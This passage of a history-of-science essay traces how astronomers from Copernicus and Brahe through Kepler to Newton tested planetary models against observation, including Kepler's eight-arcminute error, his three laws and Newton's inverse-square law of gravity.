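The line from Earth to Mars, M − E, points in the same direction whether one holds the Sun or the Earth still, so changing the centre alone cannot improve any predicted angle. Copernicus also replaced the equant with small extra circles, which work like the next terms in a mathematical series. For Mars, these circles match Ptolemy's equant to about 4′ of longitude, according to *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*.

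Copernicus fitted his numbers much as Ptolemy had. Gardner reports that he calculated the offset of Saturn's orbit twice, from three of Ptolemy's oppositions and then from three of his own. The size of the offset was about the same, but its direction had shifted considerably over the centuries.

Tycho Brahe compared both systems with the sky for most of his life. He made his first comparison on 1 May 1564, aged seventeen. Ptolemy's system was more accurate for Venus and Saturn, and Copernicus's for Mars and Jupiter. An essay in the online review Inference collects the comparisons from his notebooks up to 1601. "Ptolemy" here means the Alfonsine Tables, and "Copernicus" mostly means the Prutenic Tables, which the Wittenberg astronomer Erasmus Reinhold computed from *De revolutionibus* and published in 1551. The table shows which came closer to the observed longitude (the position along the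 zodiac).

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Copernicus's predictions were clearly more accurate for the three outer planets, and Ptolemy's for the Sun. Ptolemy did better overall in latitude, the distance north or south of the Sun's path. His predictions were closer in 118 comparisons and Copernicus's in 76, and for Mars the count was 38 to 17. Copernicus did better on the timing of lunar eclipses. In September 1578, for instance, the Copernican forecast for the start of an eclipse was off by 10 minutes and the Alfonsine forecast by 70.

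The counts overstate the evidence because many observations come from neighbouring nights, between which the errors hardly change. Ptolemy's predictions for Saturn were more accurate than Copernicus's for sixteen observations, but fifteen of these date from February to April 1600, and his typical margin was only 3′. When Copernicus's predictions for Saturn were more accurate, the typical margin was 2°.

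Kuhn wrote in 1957 that the Prutenic Tables were better for most purposes, but in 1962 that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's. The essay in Inference agrees with his 1957 view and concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory. Observations gave them a good reason to adopt the Copernican tables, at least for the outer planets, but not the theory. The arrangement of the circles doesn't affect the predicted angles, so the improvement must have come mainly from the parameters, which a Ptolemaic astronomer could also have used.

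In August 1593 both sets of tables failed badly. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, gives the figures from Brahe's log book:

| | Longitude of Mars | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Brahe's observation | 346°7½′ | |
| Copernican tables | 342°0′ | −4°7½′ |
| Alfonsine tables | 351°26′ | +5°18½′ |

Gingerich traces the Copernican error to the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy's epicycles turned at a constant speed, and Copernicus kept the speed constant when he replaced them with the Earth's orbit. The Earth actually moves faster when it is nearer the Sun, and its orbit is less off-centre than Copernicus thought. Misplacing the Earth mattered most when Mars was close, and the error recurred after 32 years, in 1625. Because Copernicus used the same Earth orbit in his model of every planet, Ptolemy's mistake affected all the models, but a single correction to that orbit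 could improve them all.

### The distance of Mars

In Ptolemy's system Mars is always farther from Earth than the Sun is, while in Copernicus's it comes as close as about half the Sun's distance. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Magini tried in 1589 to build a Ptolemaic theory that agreed with the Prutenic Tables, but Kepler objected that it could not reproduce the Copernican distances for Mars.

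Brahe set out to measure the distance to Mars. If the Earth spins, it carries an observer thousands of kilometres between an evening sighting of Mars and another before dawn, so a nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars. The shift is the same if the heavens turn instead. Astronomers still accepted Ptolemy's distance for the Sun, about 1,200 Earth radii. Using that figure, the greatest possible shift would be about 6′ if Mars were as far away as the Sun and 11′ if it were half as far. Brahe could usually measure to 2′ or better.

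His attempt in 1582 failed, and in 1585 he got a negative shift, which is impossible at any distance. He suspected that the atmosphere was bending the light of objects near the horizon, and drew up tables to correct for this. In 1587 the corrected result matched Copernicus, and he wrote to several correspondents that he had succeeded. But his correction was wrong, because he had derived it using the accepted distance of the Sun. He discovered the mistake when he made a new table from observations of Jupiter, and he stopped mentioning the result.

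The Sun is about twenty times farther away than he assumed, so the shift he was looking for was only about half an arcminute. He had chosen a new kind of case that could distinguish the two systems, and his conclusion was correct, but his reason for it was wrong.

### Osiander's preface and the claim to truth

*De revolutionibus* opens with an unsigned preface by Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who oversaw the printing, advising readers not to take its theory as true. He argued that human reason cannot reach the true laws of the heavens, that different hypotheses can explain the same motion, and that a hypothesis need not be true or even probable if it gives correct calculations. He also thought the theory had absurd consequences if taken literally, such as that Venus should look four times wider at some times than at others. Ptolemy's model has the same problem, since its distance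 to Venus varies by a factor of six, from about 17 to 103 in the model's units.

Copernicus believed that the Earth really moves. Gardner points out that Copernicus answered the physical objections to a moving Earth, which he would not have needed to do if the motion were only a device for calculation. He probably believed that his small circles were real too. He wrote that two arrangements of circles would give the Earth the same apparent motion, and that it was not easy to decide which of them "exists in the heaven". Rheticus crossed out the preface in two copies of the book, and Kepler revealed in 1609 that Osiander had written the preface.

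Most astronomers of the next half-century nevertheless read the book as Osiander had recommended. At Wittenberg, Reinhold copied the principle of uniform motion in red ink onto the title page of his copy and made few notes on the arguments for a moving Earth. His colleague Caspar Peucer used Copernicus's parameters but rejected the theory as contrary to Scripture and Aristotle's physics. Thomas Blundeville wrote in an English textbook of 1594 that Copernicus, with the help of the "false supposition" that the Earth moves, "hath made truer demonstrations".

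Gardner uses these cases to work out when astronomers took a theory literally. They tended to call a theory false, however useful, if it conflicted with physics, other accepted knowledge such as Scripture, or observations. They doubted it, without necessarily calling it false, if it left quantities undetermined, predicted nothing new, rested on a narrow range of evidence, or dealt with things they thought beyond human knowledge. The planets' distances were important to whether readers took Copernicus's theory literally. Most of the early readers who treated it as a device did not mention the distances, while Rheticus and Kepler emphasized them.

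This fits the record well, but the sample is small, and the influence could also run the other way, since someone who had already decided that the Earth stands still had little reason to study distances that depended on its moving.

Both sides could claim successful predictions, so prediction did not settle the matter. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius argued in 1581 that Ptolemy's circles must be real, since he could use them to predict whether there would be an eclipse in September 1583. Kepler replied to this kind of argument that a successful prediction supports only the assumptions needed to derive it. For example, both systems predict the daily rising and setting of the stars because both include the right relative motion between the Earth and the sky. This success therefore does not support the further claim that the sky, rather than the Earth, turns.

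### Brahe's resting Earth

In 1588 Brahe published his compromise, which is Copernicus's system with the Earth held fixed and the Sun circling it. The Sun, Earth and planets have the same positions relative to one another in both systems, and only their positions relative to the stars differ. Mars still comes within half the Sun's distance from the Earth and still moves retrograde at opposition, and the planets' distances can still be calculated from the angles. Brahe could explain nearly everything that Copernicus explained by moving the Earth, because in his system all the planets circle the moving Sun.

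Brahe read Copernicus closely, and beside the passage on the "symmetry of the universe" he wrote that the evidence of the planets agreed precisely with the Earth's motion and strengthened Copernicus's hypotheses. He still rejected that motion. He called the Earth "a lazy, sluggish body unfit for motion", a remark quoted in Gingerich's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, and nobody could yet explain physically how it could move unnoticed. In Brahe's own system the path of Mars crosses that of the Sun, which would be impossible if solid spheres carried them. But he had concluded from his observations of comets, which would have had to pass through such spheres, that the spheres did not exist.

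Brahe's best argument against a moving Earth came from the stars. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift back and forth over the year, an effect called *stellar parallax*. Brahe found no such shift. If a star shifts by less than 1′ either way, it must be at least 3,400 times as far away as the Sun, while Saturn is only about 9 times as far. Copernicans therefore had to accept an enormous empty gap between Saturn and the stars. They also had to accept enormous stars, because a star that looks 1′ wide at that distance would be as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The stars' apparent widths were an optical illusion, but no one knew that in 1590.

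*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* argues that most people today would have rejected the moving Earth on the evidence available then. That is probably right, and Brahe's position was reasonable. But in his system it is a coincidence that the Sun's path round the Earth has a size and period that fit between those of Venus and Mars, as a planet's would. Copernicus's system explains the fit, because the orbit is the Earth's and the Earth is a planet between Venus and Mars.

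### How astronomers detected the Earth's motion

Telescope observations ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement first. He had placed Venus's epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, so we could never see Venus fully lit. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which meant it had to pass behind the Sun as well as in front of it. Gingerich thinks this essentially shifted opinion in favour of Copernicus, but the phases were equally good evidence for Brahe's system.

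Direct evidence of the Earth's motion took more than another century. The English astronomer James Bradley was looking for stellar parallax when he found a yearly shift of a different kind, which he explained in 1729. Starlight seems to come from slightly ahead of a moving observer, as falling rain does to someone running. The Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which tilts the light by up to

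1/10,000 of a radian ≈ 20″

This effect, the *aberration of starlight*, has the same maximum size for every star, however far away, and it peaks three months out of step with parallax. Friedrich Bessel measured parallax itself in 1838, for a faint star called 61 Cygni. The shift was about 0.3″, about 200 times too small for Brahe to have seen, and it put the star roughly 700,000 times as far away as the Sun.

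By then nearly all astronomers already accepted that the Earth moves, mainly because of Newton's physics. A follower of Brahe could still have kept the Earth at rest by giving every star a small yearly motion in time with the Sun. But that would have brought back Ptolemy's unexplained yearly circles, for thousands of stars instead of five planets.

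## Kepler: an error of eight arcminutes and the search for causes

Kepler accepted the Earth's motion more than a century before Bradley found direct evidence of it, and he thought Copernicus had not followed the idea through. Copernicus measured the planets' orbits from the mean Sun, an empty point in space, and had only the Earth travel at a constant speed. Because Kepler believed that the Sun drives the planets, he measured every orbit from the real Sun and expected the Earth to speed up and slow down like any other planet.

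Kepler got the observations he needed when he joined Brahe in Prague in 1600. Gingerich says Brahe's planetary positions were accurate to 2′. They may have been good only to about 4′, the figure Kuhn gives in *The Copernican Revolution*, but even that is more than twice the accuracy of the best ancient observers. Brahe gave Kepler the problem of Mars and died the next year. Kepler finished the work in 1605, but a dispute with Brahe's heirs delayed his *Astronomia nova* (*New Astronomy*) until 1609.

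Ptolemy and Copernicus had tried, without much success, to account for Mars's movements north and south of the Sun's path by giving the planet's orbit a varying tilt. Once Kepler used the real Sun, he soon found that a constant tilt of 1°50′ was enough, with the plane of the orbit passing through the Sun.

### Right directions, wrong distances

Kepler's trial model of Mars was in Ptolemy's style, with a circular orbit, the Sun off-centre, and an equant on the other side of the centre. Ptolemy had put the centre halfway between the Sun's counterpart in his model, the Earth, and the equant. Kepler thought this arbitrary and used observations to determine the spacing, so he had four numbers to find: the Sun's distance from the centre, the equant's distance from the centre, the direction of Mars's farthest point from the Sun, and a date when Mars was there. He fitted them to four oppositions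 by trial and error, and asked his readers to pity him for going through it at least seventy times. He found that the Sun was 0.11332 of the radius from the centre, and the equant 0.07232.

Kepler tested the model on eight more oppositions. It matched them with an average error of about 50″ and a maximum of 2′12″, according to the Tufts University lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014). This was as good as Brahe's data allowed. Kepler always fitted the model to the same four oppositions, but the other eight were not a strictly independent test, because his manuscripts show that he kept checking his solutions against further oppositions as he improved the data.

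At opposition the Earth lies on the line from the Sun to Mars, so an observer can measure the direction of Mars from the Sun but not its distance. Kepler used the tilt of Mars's orbit to check the distances separately. Mars at opposition usually appears a little north or south of the Sun's path, and this displacement, called its latitude, looks larger the nearer Mars is to the Earth. From the latitudes, Kepler found that the Sun had to be between 0.080 and 0.099 from the centre, well below 0.113. Observations away from opposition supported the same conclusion. Half the distance from the Sun to the equant is 0.0928, so Ptolemy's halfway rule gave roughly the right distances.

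The trial model had predicted new cases of the same kind almost perfectly but failed on a different kind. Kepler concluded that "something among those things we have assumed must be false", either the circle, the equant or both. He still used the model to calculate the direction of Mars from the Sun on any date, in place of observations he didn't have, and called it his "vicarious", or substitute, hypothesis.

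### Where the eight arcminutes come from

When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, the distances improved but the directions went wrong by up to 8′. The size of this error follows from some algebra in *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026). Let e be the eccentricity, and let M be an angle that grows evenly with time, starting when the planet is closest to the Sun. On a true elliptical orbit, the planet's direction from the Sun, in radians, is

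M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M

plus much smaller terms in e³ and beyond. In the equant model, let the equant be 2e from the Sun and the centre a distance s from the Sun, both as fractions of the radius. The direction is then

M + 2e sin M + s·e sin 2M

The first two terms agree wherever the centre is. If the centre is halfway, s = e and the last term is e² sin 2M, which differs from the ellipse by

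(e²/4) sin 2M

For Mars, e is 0.093, so the largest difference is 0.093²/4 = 0.00216 radians, or about 7.4′. It occurs when M is 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°, which astronomers call the octants.

The same formulas explain why the trial model did so well. The last term in its formula matches the ellipse's if s is 5/4 of e, which divides the distance from Sun to equant in the ratio 5:3. Kepler's fit had divided it 4.7:3, which leaves an error of less than 1′ from this term. But the distances are right at the nearest and farthest points only if s equals e, so no position of the circle's centre meets both conditions.

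Kepler was also lucky to be working on Mars. For Jupiter and Saturn, e²/4 is only 2′ or 3′, and for Venus and the Earth it is far below 1′. For Mercury it is about 36′, but Mercury is hard to observe.

Kepler could have accepted an error of 8′. He noted that Ptolemy had claimed no better than 10′ for his own observations, and he thanked God for Brahe's, without which nobody would have seen the problem. He wrote that these eight minutes "will have led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy" (translation from Kepler's Discovery, *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*). He was perhaps a little generous to the ancients, because the 8′ is an error in direction as seen from the Sun. Gingerich points out that from the Earth, it grows to nearly half a degree when Mars is close. A careful observer in antiquity could have noticed an error that large, but the older models had errors of several degrees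 that would have hidden it.

### The Earth's orbit, the area law and the ellipse

Most of those larger errors came from the Earth's orbit. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, when the Earth is about 43 days short of finishing its second lap. Two sightings 687 days apart show Mars in one place from two points on the Earth's orbit, and with several such sightings Kepler could work out the Earth's orbit by triangulation. His results for the Sun's distance from the centre of the orbit ranged from 0.015 to 0.025 of the radius, but they all put the centre roughly halfway between the Sun and the point about which the Earth's motion looked uniform. He settled on 0.018, half of Brahe's figure. Gingerich writes that this correction alone cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5° to about half a degree.

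Kepler could also check the halved offset by measuring the Sun's apparent width over the year. If the offset is half as large, the Sun's distance varies half as much, and so does its apparent width. Kepler's own measurements were not very convincing. Giovanni Cassini settled the matter in 1655 by measuring the Sun's image in the church of San Petronio in Bologna, as *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) recounts.

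Kepler had a physical reason to expect the Earth's speed to vary. He supposed that the Sun rotates and sweeps the planets round with a force that weakens in proportion to distance, so that a planet twice as far away moves half as fast. Kuhn notes that Kepler based this rule on almost no observations. The rule implies that if an orbit is divided into short stretches of equal length, the time a planet spends on each is proportional to its distance from the Sun. To find the time for a longer stretch, Kepler had to add up many distances. He found that the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet gave nearly the same answer with less work. This became the *area law*, now called Kepler's second law, which states that the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area law is exact for a planet moving under the Sun's pull alone, even though Kepler introduced it as an approximation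 to the distance rule, which is slightly wrong.

With the area law and a circular orbit, Mars's computed position was 8′21″ too far ahead in one octant and 8′1″ too far behind in another. The error was again about eight arcminutes because the last term for a circle with the area law is (3/2)e² sin 2M. Its coefficient differs from the ellipse's by e²/4, as the halfway equant's does, but in the opposite direction.

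Triangulated distances also showed that the circle was too wide. At the three points that Kepler's Discovery lists, Mars was 380, 783 and 789 parts closer to the Sun than it would have been on the circle, where the radius of the Earth's orbit is 100,000 parts. Kepler next tried an egg-shaped path, which he derived from another physical idea and approximated with an ellipse 0.858% narrower than the circle. The errors at the octants were again about 8′, but with opposite signs. The right path therefore had to lie midway between the two, and an ellipse 0.429% narrower than the circle removed the errors. Mars moves on this ellipse with the Sun at one *focus*, which is Kepler's first law. The foci are two points whose distances from the planet always add up to the same total. On a drawing 10 cm across, the flattening is less than half a millimetre.

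Kepler checked the finished model against 28 of Brahe's sightings of Mars from around seven oppositions. The average error was under 3′ and the largest under 6′. According to a modern recalculation, three of the four worst errors came mainly from bad observations.

### Was Kepler a curve fitter?

Writers on AI often treat Kepler's work as curve fitting. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) classes his laws as equations that fitted the data but lacked the principles to explain it. The paper compares such laws to the output of symbolic regression, software that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers.

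There is a good deal to be said for this. Kepler had no law of force from which the ellipse follows, and Newton wrote in 1686 that Kepler knew the orbit was oval and "guest it to be elliptical". The third law, which Kepler found in 1618, is closer still to plain curve fitting. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. With the Earth's year and distance as units, Mars has a period of 1.881 and a distance of 1.524, and

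1.881² ≈ 3.54 and 1.524³ ≈ 3.54

Astronomers already knew every planet's orbital period and average distance from the sun, so, as Kuhn points out, Kepler's third law did not let them calculate anything new at the time. Kepler was just as fond of his idea that the five regular solids, nested between the planets' spheres, fixed the sizes of the orbits and explained why there were exactly six planets. The seventh planet, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, fit the third law but contradicted the explanation based on the solids. Kepler had no theory he could have used to decide which of the two patterns to trust.

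Kepler would have rejected the label, as Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge. The full title of his book describes the work as an astronomy based on causes, or a celestial physics. When his friend David Fabricius matched the observations equally well with a set of circles, Kepler replied that the model was a beautiful daughter of geometry who would lure husbands away from his own daughters, born of physics. He left Fabricius's model out of the book.

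Kepler's method is better evidence that he was searching for causes than the name he gave his work. Someone who only wanted to fit directions would have stopped at the trial model, which was already as accurate as the data. Kepler's physics gave him reasons to use the real Sun, to vary the Earth's speed and to try the area law, all of which turned out to be right. His choice of the ellipse, which Newton called a guess, was also better supported than that word suggests. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* argues that, given the area law, Brahe's data leave almost no choice but the ellipse. The weak point is the area law itself, since the main evidence for it was that it led to such a good orbit.

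Kepler's physics also led him into errors. He derived the egg-shaped path from it, and he had the Sun pushing the planets along their orbits because he thought they would otherwise stop. His explanation of the third law implied that a planet's density is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the Sun, which would make Saturn about a third as dense as the Earth. The real figure is about an eighth, though nobody could measure it then. "Curve fitting" therefore describes the three laws better than it describes his search for them, which was guided by ideas about causes. Those ideas were wrong, but the laws he found with their help describe the planets' motion very accurately.

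### The Rudolphine Tables and two transits

Kepler published his orbits for all the planets in the *Rudolphine Tables* in 1627. He had derived the ellipse from Brahe's observations of Mars and extended it to the other planets. According to *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), Brahe's observations of those planets could not distinguish an ellipse from an off-centre circle.

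The best-known tests were transits, when Mercury or Venus crosses the face of the Sun. *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631* describes a tract Kepler issued forecasting one of each for 1631, but he died in 1630. The transit of Venus was not visible from Europe, but Pierre Gassendi, in Paris, saw Mercury cross the Sun on 7 November 1631.

Jeremiah Horrox (now usually spelled Horrocks) saw the next transit of Venus from a village north of Liverpool in November 1639. Kepler had not drawn attention to this transit because his published daily positions stopped at 1636. Gingerich (2005) notes in *Credentialing Kepler* that it nevertheless follows from Kepler's tables. Horrox had corrected the tables with his own observations and expected the transit to begin no earlier than three in the afternoon. At a quarter past three the clouds parted and he saw Venus just inside the Sun's edge.

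Smith's *Pierre Gassendi and the Transit of Mercury* (2014) gives the errors for 1631. For 1639, Horrox's *The Transit of Venus over the Sun* lists where each astronomer had placed the *node*, the point where Venus's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The table shows how far each position was from Horrox's own value. Longomontanus had been Brahe's assistant, and Lansberg was a follower of Copernicus.

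| | Kepler | Longomontanus | Lansberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 1631, error in longitude | 13′ | over 4° | over 1° |
| Venus 1639, error in the node | 8′ | 1°9′ | 1°31′ |

Copernicus's tables put Venus 3°35′ from the Sun when the two were actually in line. Venus was passing the Sun at about 1°38′ a day, so the tables were off by more than two days.

Predicting these transits was a harder test than predicting next year's positions of Mars. Both meant predicting a planet's direction in the sky, but Mercury and Venus are normally lost in the Sun's glare when they pass between it and the Earth, so astronomers had fitted their models to other parts of the orbits. Predicting a transit also required getting the planet's latitude right. *William Crabtree's Venus transit observation* credits Kepler's approach with giving the nodes a definite place, opposite each other with the Sun between them.

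Smith says that nearly all serious astronomers used the ellipse after Gassendi published his result. But this one observation gave only limited support for the ellipse, because Kepler's tables differed from their rivals in several ways, and astronomers could not tell from the transit how much of the improvement came from the ellipse. Most astronomers still avoided the area law, which made calculation laborious, and instead used an equant at the empty focus. For Mars, this brings back an error of e²/4, the same 7.4′.

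Kepler's laws do not give the planets' sizes. Gassendi at first mistook Mercury for a sunspot because it was so small, according to Cambridge Blog's *Observing transits of Mercury from 1631 to now* (2019). Astronomers had expected a disc about 2 arcminutes wide, but it was about 20 arcseconds wide.

### What the three laws leave out

Kepler's laws support some conclusions about how a changed solar system would behave. A new planet three times as far from the Sun as the Earth should follow an ellipse and take √27, or about 5.2, years to go round. But the laws describe each planet's motion as if the others did not exist, and Kepler knew that this was not quite enough. In a letter of 1625 he wrote that Jupiter, Saturn and Mars showed a further irregularity that would take centuries of observation to analyse.

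The laws also contain no masses, so they would predict the same ellipse if the Sun lost half its mass. Kepler's physics did predict the effect of changing the mass of Mars. He thought that matter resists motion, so a Mars of the same size with ten times the matter would take ten times as long to orbit the Sun. In Newton's theory, its period would hardly change. The omission of the Sun's mass matters in the third law. With the Earth's year and distance as units, the square of the period divided by the cube of the distance is 1 for every planet. Kepler found that this ratio is also roughly constant among the moons of Jupiter, but its value for them is about 1,050, and nothing in his laws explains the difference.

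## Newton: orbits derived from a law of force

Kepler's laws don't explain why the ratio of period squared to distance cubed is about 1,050 times as large for Jupiter's moons as for the planets. In Newton's theory, the ratio is larger because Jupiter has about 1/1,050 of the Sun's mass. Newton reached this result by treating every orbit as evidence about a force.

In the summer of 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley asked Newton how a planet would move if the Sun pulled it with a force that weakened with the square of the distance. Christopher Wren had offered a book worth forty shillings to anyone who could prove that such a force produces Kepler's ellipses, as Smeenk and Schliesser recount in *Newton’s Principia*. Newton sent Halley nine pages that November. Over the next three years he expanded them into the five-hundred-page *Philosophiae naturalis principia mathematica* (*Mathematical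 Principles of Natural Philosophy*, 1687), or *Principia*.

Kepler's laws were not yet established in Newton's time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and only two of them used the area law.

### Equal areas and a force towards one centre

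Newton started from three laws of motion. A body left alone keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. A force changes that motion in proportion to its strength and in the direction the force acts. When one body pushes or pulls another, the second pushes or pulls back equally hard. A planet therefore needs a force only to bend its path, not to push it along as Kepler had thought.

Suppose a planet travels from A to B in one second, with the Sun at S. If no force acts, it continues in the next second to a point c on the same line, and Bc is as long as AB. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal bases on one line and share the tip S, so their areas are equal.

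If the planet gets a sudden tug towards the Sun at B, the tug adds a motion parallel to BS, so the planet arrives at C instead of c. Because the line cC is parallel to BS, the triangles SBc and SBC have the same height above their shared side SB, so their areas are equal too. As the intervals between tugs get shorter, the tugs approach a continuous force and the path approaches a curve. The line from the Sun to the planet still sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

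The proof works for a tug of any strength, as long as it points at S. Newton also proved the converse, so equal areas hold exactly when the force points to one centre. This turned Kepler's shortcut into a way of measuring the direction of a force. Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, note that departures from the area law also indicate the force's direction. The force points somewhat ahead of the Sun if the planet sweeps out area at an increasing rate, and behind it if the rate is decreasing.

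### From the planets' periods to the inverse square

The strength of the force is easiest to find for a circular orbit. In a short time t, a planet moving at speed v would travel a distance vt in a straight line and end up about v²t²/2r outside its circle of radius r. To stay on the circle, it has to fall that far towards the Sun. A body with acceleration a falls at²/2 in the same time, so a = v²/r. The planet covers the circumference 2πr in one period T, which makes v equal to 2πr/T, and therefore

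a = 4π²r/T²

By Kepler's third law, T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives

a = 4π²/(kr²)

A planet twice as far from the Sun therefore accelerates towards it a quarter as much. Halley and Wren already knew this. Newton proved that a planet moving on an ellipse and sweeping out equal areas about the focus must also be under an inverse-square force.

Newton avoided relying on the ellipse as evidence for gravity, though textbooks often present it that way. If the force points to the centre of an ellipse instead of a focus, it has to increase in proportion to distance. Planetary orbits are so nearly circular that the focus and the centre lie close together, so an orbit that is only approximately Keplerian could come from a force nothing like an inverse square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that Newton looked for premises that could be slightly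 wrong without spoiling the conclusion. Kepler's third law is one of these, because if periods increased as the 1.51 power of distance instead of the 1.5 power, the force would fall off as the 2.02 power instead of the square.

The planets' orbits also give consistent measurements of the Sun's pull. Myrvold and Harper used each planet's period and distance to calculate the acceleration the Sun would produce at a common distance of seven times the Earth's. The results for Mercury through Jupiter agree to within 0.2%, and Saturn's is less than 1% higher.

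### Measuring the law from a single orbit

Newton found a more sensitive test, which needs only one planet. A planet on a slightly off-centre orbit goes round the Sun and also moves in and out. If the force varies as r to the power n − 3, and the orbit is nearly circular, the in-and-out motion repeats √n times for each trip round the Sun. Between its nearest and farthest points the planet therefore turns through

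180°/√n

| How the force varies | n | Angle from nearest to farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| as 1/r² | 1 | 180° |
| the same at every distance | 3 | 104° |
| in proportion to r | 4 | 90° |

Of all these forces, only the inverse square puts the farthest point exactly opposite the nearest. If the power were 2.01 instead of 2, n would be 0.99 and the angle 180.9°. The nearest point would advance by 1.8° on every lap, or about 96° a century for Mars. Mars's nearest point actually moves by less than half a degree a century against the stars. Because the drift accumulates, astronomers can determine the power very precisely even from rough observations.

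The Moon didn't quite fit an inverse-square law. Its nearest point to Earth advances by about 3° per orbit, which implies that the force weakens with distance to the power of 2 and 4/243, not exactly 2. Newton attributed the small difference to the Sun's pull on the Moon, but to make this work he used a value for the Sun's effect that was twice the one he gave later in the same book. With the correct value, his calculation explained only about half of the advance, and he did not make this easy for readers to notice.

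The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut found the same discrepancy in the 1740s and proposed adding a small 1/r⁴ term to the law. Adding a term just to remove one error would have been curve fitting. In 1748 Clairaut repeated the calculation more carefully and found that the terms he had dropped as negligible accounted for the missing half, so the inverse-square law needed no correction. Leonhard Euler, who had doubted the law, wrote that only this discovery had solidly established it.

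### The Moon and the falling stone

Newton's argument so far concerned only the heavens, and he connected it to the ground by comparing the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, and a stone at the surface is one radius away. If the Earth's gravity reaches the Moon and weakens as the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the stone's:

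9.81/3,600 ≈ 0.00272 m/s²

The Moon's real acceleration follows from its distance, 3.82 × 10⁸ metres, and its period of 27.3 days, or 2.36 × 10⁶ seconds:

4π² × 3.82 × 10⁸ / (2.36 × 10⁶)² ≈ 0.00271 m/s²

In one minute the Moon falls about 4.9 metres away from a straight line, which is how far a stone falls in one second.

Newton took the stone's acceleration from Christiaan Huygens, who had measured it to four figures in pendulum experiments. Newton argued that the force on the Moon must be ordinary gravity. If it were a different force, both forces would act on a Moon lowered to the ground, and it would fall twice as fast as a stone.

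Newton did not adjust any number in the law to get this agreement, but he had some choice about which value to use for the Moon's distance. Most astronomers' estimates lay between 59 and 60½ Earth radii, and at 59 the two accelerations would have differed by over 5%.

Newton also had to justify measuring distance from the Earth's centre, since a stone is much closer to the ground beneath it than to the far side of the Earth. He proved that, under an inverse-square law, a uniform sphere pulls on everything outside it as if all its matter were at the centre.

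### One law for all matter

Newton still had to find out what determines the strength of the pull. He made pendulums with equal weights of gold, silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, wood, water and wheat in identical boxes, and they all swung at the same rate. A body's weight therefore depends on how much matter it contains, its *mass*, and not on the kind of matter. The same is true of the Sun's pull, which accelerates Jupiter and its moons equally. Otherwise, the moons' orbits would be visibly displaced from Jupiter.

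By the third law of motion, if the Sun pulls Jupiter, then Jupiter pulls the Sun equally hard. The force between them must therefore be proportional to both masses. In modern notation, two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is the same number everywhere. Newton concluded that every particle of matter attracts every other in this way.

Roger Cotes, the mathematician who edited the second edition of the *Principia*, noticed a gap in this step. He pointed out that if an invisible hand were pushing a planet into its orbit, the equal and opposite force would act on the hand, not on the Sun. Newton had assumed that the Sun and planet act on each other. Smeenk and Schliesser think he had no argument for this from the observations, though its consequences later supported it.

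One consequence was that astronomers could compare the masses of bodies nobody could visit. For a small body orbiting a mass M, the law gives

T²/r³ = 4π²/(GM)

so a lighter central body means a larger ratio. Jupiter's moon Callisto takes 0.0457 years to go round at 0.0126 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 0.0457²/0.0126³ is about 1,050, the number at the start of this section. Newton's own figure for Jupiter was 1/1,067 of the Sun's mass. He could do the same for Saturn and the Earth, but not for Mercury or Venus, which have no moons. Huygens was amazed that Newton could work out how strong gravity would feel to an inhabitant of Jupiter.

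Newton assumed that comets, a new kind of case, obeyed the same law. He fitted a parabola to a few sightings of a comet and compared the curve with the other sightings. For the comet of 1723, the calculated and observed positions never differed by more than 1′. Comets also pass between the planets' orbits and cross them at steep angles, so they test the law where no planet goes. Halley used the same method to forecast a comet's return.

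Newton had less success with the tides. He identified their cause but could not calculate them. The Moon pulls the ocean facing it more strongly than it pulls the Earth's centre, and pulls the centre more strongly than the ocean on the far side. The water therefore tends to rise on both sides, which explains why most coasts have two high tides a day. But Newton ignored the Earth's rotation and the sideways part of the pull, which is the part that matters most. His estimate of the Moon's effect relative to the Sun's, based on the heights of tides, was more than twice the correct value.

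### Why Kepler's laws are only approximate

If the planets pull on the Sun, the Sun cannot stay still. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and has 1/1,050 of the Sun's mass, so the two orbit a point about 740,000 km from the Sun's centre, just outside its surface. Newton used this to settle the dispute between Copernicus and Brahe. The Earth is far too light for the Sun to circle it, and the fixed point is the centre of gravity of the whole system, which always lies in or near the Sun.

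The planets also pull on one another. When Jupiter passes Saturn, it pulls on Saturn with about 1/200 of the Sun's force. In an early draft, Newton wrote that a planet traces a new orbit each time it goes around the Sun, and that taking all these pulls into account at once "would exceed the force of human wit".

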